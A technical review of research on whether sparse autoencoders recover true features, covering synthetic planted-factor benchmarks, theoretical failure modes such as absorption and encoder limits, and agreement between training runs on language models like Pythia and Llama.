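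The chance level is much higher when N is small. The squared cosines of a unit vector with N perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a typical squared cosine is 1/N, and a typical cosine is about 0.04 in 768 dimensions and 0.35 in eight. In the small synthetic setting of Song and colleagues, with 16 atoms in eight dimensions, the best of 16 random atoms has an average cosine of about 0.6 with a given direction. The formula gives 0.83 because it is accurate only when N is much larger than ln K. One-to-one matching lowers the average, but a GT-MCC of 0.5 would still be unimpressive in this setting. The same score would be far above chance for Pythia-160M.

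*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) describes how the angles between random vectors depend on the dimension N. If N is fixed and the number of vectors grows, the smallest angle between any two of them goes to zero. If N grows fast enough relative to the logarithm of the number of vectors, all the angles approach 90 degrees. In an example between these extremes, with 50 vectors in 30 dimensions, chance alone can produce a cosine of 0.615 for the closest of the 1225 pairs. The best match for one particular vector is usually weaker.

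Uniformly random atoms may also be too easy a baseline. Two SAEs trained on the same activations both tend to place atoms where the activations vary most, which raises the cosines between their atoms even if the SAEs have no feature in common. For example, if 4096 atoms lay at random in a 50-dimensional part of the activation space, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.5 instead of 0.15. Comparisons of training runs can guard against this by keeping the trained SAEs and shuffling only the matches. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) did this, and none of its 4608 shuffled pairs passed the test.

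## Do sparse autoencoders recover features planted in synthetic data?

GT-MCC compares atoms with the true directions, which nobody knows for a language model. Labels show which inputs contain French, but not which direction the network uses for French, or whether it has a single factor for it at all. Researchers can test recovery directly only by planting the factors themselves. They choose d directions, add up a few of them with random strengths to make each input, and train an SAE on these sums. The SAE never receives the directions themselves, so researchers can use them afterwards to check which ones it recovered.

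### As many latents as factors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3200 factors, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. The factors fired independently, with strengths around 1, and about 20 were active on an average input. In the constant regime, every factor fired on 0.625% of inputs. In the variable regime, the rates ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, to imitate the many rarely active features of real SAEs. Each SAE had 3200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so K equals d and an ideal SAE would have exactly one atom per factor.

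The study compared TopK SAEs with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary from input to input. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs combine the BatchTopK rule with nested groups of latents. For each factor, Korznikov and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity with any atom, using 0.8 as the cut-off for a match.

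In the constant regime, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3200 factors (BatchTopK matched 3). TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In the variable regime, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the factors and the other three recovered 7–9%.

The cut-off for a match is lenient. If two factors have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, an atom halfway between them has a cosine of 0.81 with each, so it counts as a match for both. In 100 dimensions, a typical factor has several neighbours with a cosine of 0.3 or more. But a lenient cut-off can only raise the scores, so it doesn't explain the failures.

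An explained variance of 67% is weak evidence that the learned atoms match the planted ones, because good reconstruction doesn't require the right dictionary. Suppose an encoder has 3200 random atoms unrelated to the planted ones and, at each step, adds the atom closest to whatever is still unexplained. The best of 3200 random atoms in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so each step removes about 12% of the remaining variance, and 20 steps remove roughly 90%. An SAE's encoder is weaker than this because it chooses all its latents at once.

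In the variable regime, the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent factors, although Matryoshka missed some of these and found a few more of medium frequency. This result looks worse when measured by factors than by firings, because the most frequent 8% of the factors produce about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% produce about 99%. TopK may therefore have missed more than half of the factors but only about 1% of the firings, though these misses still matter to someone looking for a rare feature.

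### Fewer latents than factors

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions and made them behave more like concepts. Their frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few factors are common and most are rare, as with words. Two thirds of the factors form 128 trees. A factor in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of a parent can fire at a time, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Weak correlations also link factors across the whole set. On average, 34 factors are active per input.

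The recommended SAE has 4096 latents, a quarter of the number of factors, because SAEs on language models are probably too narrow as well. The benchmark has three main scores for recovery:

- GT-MCC is averaged over the 4096 matched pairs and not over all the factors, so an SAE can score 1 while missing three quarters of them.
- Uniqueness is the number of different factors that are the closest match of some atom, divided by the number of latents. It falls when several atoms crowd around one factor.
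- F1 treats each latent as a detector for the factor closest to its atom. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the factor is present, and recall is the share of the factor's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 15 to 45 active latents, with five random seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best, with an F1 of about 0.88 and a GT-MCC of 0.78, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored nearly the same. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, and no setting brought F1 close to 1. For comparison, logistic regression probes trained with the true labels on the 4096 most frequent factors reached an F1 of 0.974.

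The fifth design, the matching pursuit SAE, picks its latents one at a time, like the greedy encoder described above. It reconstructed the data best but recovered the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the planted directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its GT-MCC and F1 fell. One would expect this if the SAE was fitting the overlap, since in fewer dimensions a wrong atom is more likely to lie near the part of the input not yet reconstructed.

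GT-MCC and F1 can also favour different settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later compared 35 SAEs on the same data and found GT-MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79. GT-MCC stayed high as the number of active latents grew, while in most designs F1 fell beyond a certain point. A latent that fires too often has low precision, but its atom can still point in the right direction.

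Part of the gap to the probes was due to tuning. In a blog post, *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, Chanin describes having Anthropic's model Claude repeatedly try changes to the SAE. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, which matched the probes, but GT-MCC rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. He also trained a decoder with 4096 atoms on the true factor values, as if it had a perfect encoder, and its GT-MCC reached only about 0.87.

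That ceiling comes from training a narrow SAE for reconstruction, since an SAE built by hand from 4096 of the true directions has a GT-MCC of 1. Suppose a parent feature always fires together with one of four equally common child features, at equal strength, and only the parent has a latent. The atom with the lowest reconstruction error is then the parent's direction plus a quarter of each child's. If the five directions are perpendicular, this atom has a cosine of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, with the parent's direction, even though the latent fires exactly when the parent does. A GT-MCC of 0.84 on this benchmark is therefore closer to the practical maximum than a comparison with 1 suggests.

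### More latents than factors

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) includes a small test with K > d. A toy network compresses 32 factors into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The SAEs have 128 latents, and a factor counts as recovered if an atom has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. With four active latents, TopK recovered all 22 factors in each of three runs. Recovery fell to 53% with six active latents, 23% with nine and 11% with thirteen. Over the same range, reconstruction error fell by a factor of more than 30.

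Chance alone explains the last figure, because 128 random atoms in eight dimensions come within a cosine of 0.9 of about 11% of all directions. With nine or thirteen active latents, there are more active latents than dimensions, so almost any dictionary can reconstruct the data and sparsity no longer favours the true one. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also attributes incorrect features to a wrong number of active latents.

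Even the perfect score covers only 22 of the 128 atoms, and the other 106 may be duplicates or mixtures.

| Study | N | K | d | Best recovery | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3200 | 3200 | TopK, 99.9% or 43% of factors | Whether latents fire correctly |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 4096 | 16,384 | Matryoshka, GT-MCC 0.78 | Factors without a matched atom |
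| *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* | 8 | 128 | 32 | TopK, all 22 represented factors | Surplus atoms |

### Why the two larger studies differ

The results of the two larger studies are hard to compare because one counts factors above a cut-off and the other averages cosines over matched pairs. The data also differ in how easily an encoder can tell which factors are active. If we estimate each factor's strength by projecting the activation onto its true direction, the other active factors add noise to the estimate. Relative to a typical strength, this noise has a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues and √(34/768) = 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. On a typical input in the Korznikov data, which has 3200 factors, dozens of inactive factors therefore look as strong as the 20 active ones. This almost never happens in SynthSAEBench, even with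 16,384 factors.

An SAE with a one-step encoder would therefore produce many wrong codes in 100 dimensions, even with a perfect dictionary. TopK's 99.9% applies only to its atoms, and its latents may still have been poor detectors. The tuned SAE on SynthSAEBench, by contrast, had accurate latents but tilted atoms.

The studies also differ on which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues reran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and averaged the highest cosine similarity for each factor. TopK again came first, with 0.64 at 20 active latents and 0.83 at 100, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best, but they didn't test plain TopK.

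The rerun may have used wider SAEs. Its appendix doesn't give their width, but an average of 0.83 over all 16,384 factors is too high for 4096 atoms. Each atom would have to match four factors on average, and an atom equally close to four perpendicular directions has a cosine of at most 0.5 with each.

Training probably matters too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the auxiliary loss of their Matryoshka SAEs because many latents had almost stopped firing, especially when few were allowed to be active. In the rerun, BatchTopK explained only 80% of the variance at 20 active latents, compared with 90% for TopK. BatchTopK can distribute the same number of active latents more freely, so its lower score suggests that its training went badly. Poor training may therefore partly explain why three designs failed almost completely in the constant regime.

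Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did well because its fixed limit on active latents leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. In an appendix, they call its advantage an artifact of the simplified setup, since TopK had no comparable advantage over partly random SAEs on a real language model. But TopK also led on SynthSAEBench, where features are hierarchical and correlated, so the simplicity of the setup can't be the whole explanation.

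### What synthetic results imply for real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Its activations are constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, the case SAEs were designed for, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data aren't harder than real activations in some other way. They estimate that the planted directions overlap about as much as a billion factors would in Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about 2300 activation dimensions. That seems a reasonable level of difficulty, though nobody knows the real number of factors.

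The argument is weaker for the 100-dimensional study. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because their factors are independent and real ones are correlated. But real models have far more dimensions, which makes recovery easier. A typical planted direction in their data has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. So an SAE could fail on their data and still do well on a language model.

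Success on planted data is less informative than failure because it shows that training can find the right dictionary when one exists, but not that a language model's activations have one. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain structure that nobody has thought to model. An SAE trained on activations with no right dictionary would still return a full set of atoms, and we could not tell from scores on synthetic data that those atoms matched no true features.

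Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their benchmark by noting that it reproduces several patterns from language models. On the benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs do the reverse, and supervised probes beat SAEs at detecting concepts. This is some evidence that comparisons between SAE designs carry over to language models, but data with a different structure could produce the same patterns. The tuned SAE is a reason for caution, because Chanin suspects that many of its improvements overfit this one synthetic model, and one of the main changes, at its original setting, seemed to break SAEs on language models.

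Networks trained on board games are an intermediate case, because researchers know the position on the board but not how the network represents it. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs perform about as well as the other designs in tests on these networks, although they lead on SynthSAEBench.

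## Why does training miss the true features?

When an SAE misses true features, the cause may lie in the loss, the optimisation or the encoder. If wrong features have a loss as low as the true ones, or lower, a better optimiser won't help. Even if the true features have the lowest loss, training may still stop at a different solution. And even with the right atoms, the encoder may be too simple to compute the right codes. Researchers have found examples of all three problems.

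### Many solutions with the same loss

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the loss of SAEs and several related methods. They assume that every activation is a sum of fixed directions with non-negative strengths, that these directions overlap only slightly, and that the factors are independent. They also assume that factors are active so rarely that almost no input has two at once. The loss is then approximately a sum with one term per factor:

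Σⱼ mⱼ‖tⱼ − Dσ(Wtⱼ)‖²,

where tⱼ is the direction of factor j, and the weight mⱼ grows with how often and how strongly the factor occurs. This loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each true direction on its own.

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without having an atom along any true direction. Suppose the true factors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a ReLU SAE has the atoms (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with the same vectors as encoder weights. The first factor activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). The second factor activates the first and third latents at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to (0, 1). Both reconstructions are exact, but no atom has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either true direction.

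This solution uses two active latents where one would be enough. If only one latent could fire at a time, zero error would require an atom along each true direction. An L1 penalty would also favour the true atoms, because their code has an L1 norm of 1 and the other code has an L1 norm of 1.41. Uniqueness therefore fails here because the sparsity constraint is too weak, which doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems for sparse codes.

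Tang and colleagues tested this on data with 1000 planted factors in 768 dimensions. About 10 factors were active per input, and the SAEs had 16,000 latents. The ReLU SAE had about 2800 active latents and recovered no factors. The cosine between each factor and its closest encoder direction averaged 0.205, barely above the 0.16 expected from random directions. The TopK SAE had 54 active latents and recovered 85% of the factors.

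### Stopping too early

Training can also end at a solution that is worse than the true one. Tang and colleagues group encoders by which latents each factor activates. Within one group, the approximate loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, so optimizing either one alone cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the lowest value. But the loss is not convex in both together, and training can reach a partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss.

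The factors are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), now with two latents, of which only one may fire at a time. If the first latent has the value 1 for both factors and the output direction (½, ½), and the second never fires, the loss is 1, although the true atoms would bring it to zero. The direction (½, ½) is the best one for these codes because it is the average of the two factors, and 1 is the best value for this direction. The second latent could remove the remaining loss, but it receives no gradient because it never fires.

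They prove that a partial minimum like this exists for every achievable pattern in which each factor activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to several factors. If K is at least d, any such pattern leaves at least one latent dead, because there are too few factors to activate every latent. This would explain why it helps to resample dead latents, which gives them new weights that point towards poorly reconstructed inputs. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with 131,072 latents reached a lower final loss with resampling than without.

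The optimisation analysis shows where training could stop but not how often it stops there. A partial minimum may be a saddle point, where changing the encoder and decoder together can lower the loss, and the noise in ordinary training can move an SAE away from it. The Llama experiment compares only losses, so it doesn't show that resampling made the features more correct.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption in a similar way. If an encoder can make one latent respond to all breeds of dog, it can also give border collies their own latent and leave the other breeds with the first. But their theorem only shows that an encoder can produce this pattern, not that training is likely to find it. Hierarchies also break the assumption that factors are independent, since a border collie is always a dog. Comparing the losses directly gives a stronger reason to expect absorption.

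### Absorption can lower the loss

In Chanin and colleagues' example of absorption, let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short". Assume that they are perpendicular and have strength 1 whenever they are present. The SAE then receives p + c for "short" and p for every other S word. The table compares two SAEs on 100 S words, 10 of which are "short".

| | Correct features | Absorbed features |
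|---|---|---|
| Atoms | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Code for other S words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents in total | 110 | 100 |
| Sum of all latent values | 110 | 104 |

The absorbed features reconstruct the data just as well and are sparser by either measure. A simple ReLU encoder can produce these codes exactly by giving the first latent the weights p − c, so that c cancels the response to p, and the second latent the weights √2c. An SAE with an L1 penalty therefore has a lower loss with absorption. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k active latents, which can then reduce the error elsewhere unless k is already larger than necessary. Better optimisation would make this kind of absorption more likely.

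The argument depends on the hierarchy, in which c occurs only when p does. If c could also occur without p, the SAE would need a third atom for that case, so absorption would require an extra latent.

It also depends partly on constant strengths. Suppose p has strength a and c has a smaller strength b. The SAE can represent b of each concept with the combined atom and the remaining a − b of p with the first latent. Two latents are active, as with the correct features, but their values sum to a + 0.41b instead of a + b. An L1 penalty therefore still favours partial absorption, in which the general latent fires too weakly.

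Comparing atoms can be misleading here. The general latent has exactly the right atom but misses every occurrence of "short". The specific latent detects "short" perfectly, even though its atom has a cosine of only 0.71 with c.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* also concludes that the loss can favour several kinds of failure, even with unlimited data. In its model, merged and split features come from the loss, while absorption and differences between random seeds arise step by step, as the features selected earlier change what remains to be reconstructed. This is compatible with the table, because the loss is lower with absorption, but the order in which an SAE learns its features may determine whether absorption occurs.

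### The wrong number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that even without a hierarchy, wrong features can give a lower loss than the true ones if the SAE is allowed fewer active latents than there are active factors. Its first experiment uses five perpendicular factors, with two active on average. One factor, A, is positively correlated with the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five factors. With an average of 1.8, the atoms for the other four factors each gained a positive component along A's direction. When A was negatively correlated with the other factors, this component was negative.

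The SAE with 1.8 active latents started from the true features, and training moved it away from them. The loss therefore caused the failure, not a bad starting point.

A simplified calculation shows why the correlation matters. Suppose factor A is present on 40% of all inputs and has no latent, so the SAE's offset supplies its average, 0.4. When factor B is active, A is present 60% of the time. If B's atom contains only B, the average squared error along A on these inputs is 0.28. Adding 0.2 of A to B's atom reduces the error to 0.24. If A were present on 20% of the inputs with B, the best addition would be −0.2, and if A and B were independent, it would be zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same effect in language models, where a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

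A larger experiment used 50 correlated factors in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. SAEs with 11 active latents learned the factors. With 5 active latents, every latent was a mixture of factors. The mean squared error was still only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the true features and the same limit, so the true features would look worse than the wrong ones on common plots of reconstruction against sparsity. With 18 active latents, the SAE also learned mixtures, although many latents were still correct, because the sparsity limit was too weak to rule out other solutions, as with the three tilted atoms.

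The right number is unknown for a language model, so the paper proposes a way to estimate it. If the atoms are clean, most of them should be nearly perpendicular to a randomly chosen activation, because most concepts are absent from it. Mixed atoms contain pieces of many concepts and should overlap with it more. The score is calculated as follows:

1. Subtract the offset from every activation in a batch, and project the result onto every atom.
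2. Sort all the projections from largest to smallest.
3. Take the value at position n′ times the batch size, where n′ is larger than any plausible number of active latents.

In the 50-factor experiment, this score was lowest at 11 active latents, the correct number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The score rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Performance on over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept, peaked near 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most have too few.

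The agreement between the two measures is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish that about 200 factors are active at a time. On one layer of Gemma, the score was nearly flat over a long range, and its lowest point was not at the bend near 200. The language model experiments used n′ = 16,000, which makes the score almost the median projection. If the projections were normally distributed around zero, the score would be only 0.03 standard deviations from zero. A shift in the whole distribution can therefore also raise the score, without any change in how mixed the atoms are.

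A single correct number of active latents may not exist. With 750 active latents on Gemma, most projections were closer to zero than with 200, but a separate group had become much larger. The paper suggests that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

### An encoder that is too simple

An SAE's encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum of the activation. Finding the best sparse code for a given dictionary is usually harder than that, because whether one atom should be active depends on the others. Take the three atoms at 120 degrees, with at most two active. The correct value of the first latent is

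z₁ = x₁ + |x₂|/√3

wherever this is positive, and zero elsewhere. A weighted sum can't produce the absolute value |x₂|, so an SAE encoder gets some codes wrong even if it has the true atoms.

An SAE learns one encoder that computes the codes for all inputs, which researchers call amortised inference. The alternative is to solve a separate optimisation problem for each input x, finding the code z that minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_K|), where D is the dictionary and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this, starts with every value in the code at zero. It then repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the error and shrinks them, which sets small ones to zero. The encoder avoids this work but is less accurate, and the loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

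Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to separate encoder errors from dictionary errors. They planted between 50 and 10,000 factors, usually with 10 active per input, and trained SAEs with K = d. During training, one chosen factor appeared only together with factors from one half of the set. The test then combined it with factors from the other half, to check whether the encoder had relied on familiar combinations. They used three kinds of measurement:

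- The cosines between learned atoms and true directions test the dictionary alone.
- Support precision is the share of active latents whose factors are really present, and support recall is the share of present factors whose latents are active. Both test which latents the encoder selects.
- The activation MCC tests the final codes, which depend on both the dictionary and the encoder.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also replaced the encoder with FISTA while keeping the SAE's dictionary, which should repair the codes if the dictionary is good. FISTA with the true dictionary had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 factors, so the problem was solvable. With the SAEs' own dictionaries, FISTA was mostly no better than the original encoders, and both had an MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4. The researchers conclude that the dictionary is the main problem.

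At 5000 factors, the atoms were poor, with cosines of about 0.2 to 0.35. The encoders also selected mostly wrong latents, as the next table shows. The recall values are calculated from the reported precision and number of active latents.

| SAE, 10 of 5000 factors active | Active latents | Precision | Recall | Recall if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 120 | 0.009 | 11% | 2.4% |
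| JumpReLU | about 300 | 0.005 | 15% | 6% |
| TopK | about 10 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.2% |

However, the main comparison used only 5000 training inputs. With 5000 factors and 10 active at a time, each factor appeared about ten times. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and updating the dictionary also failed at this size, with cosines of about 0.25. So we can't tell from this experiment whether large dictionaries are hard to learn or whether there was too little data. By contrast, *Sparse but Wrong* trained its SAEs on at least 500 million tokens.

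With 100 factors, the TopK results suggest that the problem is the encoder rather than the dictionary. The TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, but its support precision was only 0.49. In the experiment that varied the amount of data, the codes from its own encoder had an MCC of about 0.35 to 0.45. When FISTA used the TopK dictionary, the MCC was about 0.87, even on the new combinations. These figures may come from slightly different settings, but the difference is large. Replacing the encoder seems to help a lot when a TopK SAE has a good dictionary, contrary to the paper's general conclusion.

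More data didn't solve this for the SAEs. With 100 factors, the TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed at or below an MCC of 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, while the classical method improved from about 0.5 on 100 inputs to 0.98 on 1,000.

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may have failed for another reason, a sparsity penalty too weak to single out the true atoms. With 100 factors, about 90% of their latents were active, and their precision was 0.1, the same as choosing latents at random. The penalty weight was 0.0001 for SAE training and 0.1 for FISTA, although the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

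On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare the methods only by how well a classifier works on their codes. Across eight text datasets on Gemma-2-2b, accuracy averaged 95.8% for the classical method, 94.6% for the TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These results show that the classical method's inference on each input is feasible with 16,384 latents and may be slightly more useful, but they don't show that the method's features are closer to the true ones.

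### Factors that are not sparse enough

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* examines an SAE whose encoder uses the atoms themselves as weights. The model has no offset and no L1 penalty. The factors are independent, all equally sparse and never negative, and the directions that overlap point partly or fully away from each other. Even if such an SAE has exactly the true directions as its atoms, its code for the factor values y is

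z = ReLU(DᵀDy).

Each latent gets the value of its own factor plus a share of every overlapping factor. Since the overlaps are negative, active factors reduce each other's latents.

For example, suppose the three atoms at 120 degrees have factor values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The first latent gets 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3, and the other two get zero. The paper calls the first latent's drop from 0.7 to 0.3 feature shrinking and the loss of the other two feature vanishing. The squared error of the code is 0.50, but that of the reconstructed activation is only 0.03, because the errors in the three latents almost cancel when the decoder adds them up. The code can therefore have a large error even when the reconstruction error is low.

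Some of this loss is unavoidable. The codes (0.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produce the same activation, so no encoder can reliably recover the original. But a better encoder would at least return (0.4, 0.2, 0) instead of (0.3, 0, 0).

Shrinking disappears if only one factor is active at a time. The paper therefore concludes that SAEs recover the true features only under extreme sparsity, where the chance that any given factor is active approaches zero. If 40 independent factors are active on average, the chance that an input has at most one active is about 10⁻¹⁶. The condition is less strict if most factors are perpendicular, since only overlapping factors interfere. In a synthetic test with 200 factors in 20 dimensions, latents responded to fewer factors as sparsity increased, as the theory predicts.

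The theorems about the best weights are less secure. According to one, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss for any K of at least d. But with a plain ReLU and no penalty, four atoms along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstruct every point in the plane without error, while true atoms 120 degrees apart leave an error whenever shrinking occurs. According to another, the solution is unique under extreme sparsity if K = d. But if those four directions are the true factors, turning all four atoms by 45 degrees also gives zero error, as in the example of tilted atoms. Both theorems need a stronger limit on the number of active latents.

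The paper also describes full recovery as "mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity". This is too strong for sparse dictionaries in general, because FISTA, when given the true dictionary, recovered codes with ten active factors almost perfectly. Shrinking comes from an encoder that measures only the overlap with each atom. An SAE with separate encoder weights and offsets may do better, though it is still limited by computing only one weighted sum per latent.

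In *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICLR workshop paper, Fumero (2026) argues that even perfect reconstruction and a correct dictionary don't guarantee correct latent codes. Fumero derives an upper bound on the remaining error that depends on how much the atoms overlap and how sparse the codes are. A lower bound comes from instability in the round trip from code to activation and back.

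In the ideal case, where the dictionary D is correct and a true code z produces the activation Dz, this instability is directly linked to the error in the latents. That error is E(Dz) − z, which is exactly the amount by which the round-trip property fails on the true code.

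## Do separate training runs find the same features?

Nobody can compare an SAE's features with the true factors of a language model, but anyone can train the SAE again with a different random seed and compare the two results. Two studies did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B had only 30% of their features in common. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a PW-MCC of 0.80 on Pythia-160M. (This is the published version of their position paper.)

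Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs, but Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most stable of seven designs.

### Why the two numbers differ

Paulo and Belrose match the latents of two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by atoms. They count a latent as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Song and colleagues ignore the encoder and average the cosines of the matched atoms. Their average doesn't show how many atoms would pass the 0.7 cut-off. If every pair of atoms has a cosine of 0.8, the average is 0.8 and all the atoms pass. If half of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average is still 0.8, but only half of the atoms pass.

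Song and colleagues also report that about 83% of their 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Given the average cosine of 0.80, this implies that roughly 48% to 83% of the pairs exceed 0.7. The share would be lower if the encoder weights had to match too.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a rule between these two. They keep the 0.7 cut-off but apply it only to atoms, and they allow several atoms to share a partner. On the language model GPT-2, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time.

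| Study | Model and number of latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Encoder weights and atoms both at 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Encoder weights and atoms both at 0.7 | 42% of latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Atoms at 0.7 | 75% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average cosine of matched atoms | 0.80 |
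| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 4096 | Average cosine of matched atoms | 0.81 |

Width explains another part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents, and their Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents as Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs. Agreement also fell when they allowed more latents to be active. Gerasimov and colleagues also found this on GPT-2, where the share of features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs fell from 62% with 32 active latents to 50% with 80.

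For each design, Song and colleagues tried several training settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. Their score of 0.80 is therefore what a TopK SAE can reach when tuned for agreement, and an SAE tuned for something else may well score lower.

The amount of training data can't explain the gap, because the SAEs trained on more data agreed less. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and Song and colleagues used 500 million. Both found that agreement rises during training, so the SAEs with more data should have agreed more, all else being equal. But Paulo and Belrose also trained on the output of a feedforward layer, while Song and colleagues trained on the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer.

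The disagreement about designs is harder to resolve. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the standard ReLU SAE had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered its average. A different penalty or training recipe might have avoided them. Gerasimov and colleagues agree with Paulo and Belrose. With about 60 active latents on GPT-2, 81% of the features of a ReLU SAE reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK. However, the ReLU SAE was less accurate, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

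### Which features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and counted the latents that occurred in only one of them. With two SAEs, 58% of the latents had no match in the other SAE. With nine, about 35% had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight other runs. The latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, and some may be nearly unique to their run.

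Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often features reappear across 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

How often a feature fires is a fairly good guide to whether it will reappear. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by frequency:

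| Firings per million tokens | Number of features | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

One likely reason is that rare features get less training. A TopK SAE mostly adjusts a latent's weights on inputs where that latent fires, and at these rates a feature in the first row fires between 50 and 1,200 times in 500 million tokens. But Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared latents that fired more often than the average shared one.

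Song and colleagues think runs also differ because of how an SAE distributes its latents. They planted ten groups of 80 factors, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents a group received grew faster than its frequency. Their fitted formula gives the most common group about 36 latents and the rarest fewer than two, although the most common group occurs only ten times as often. With so few latents for the rare factors, different runs can easily learn different ones.

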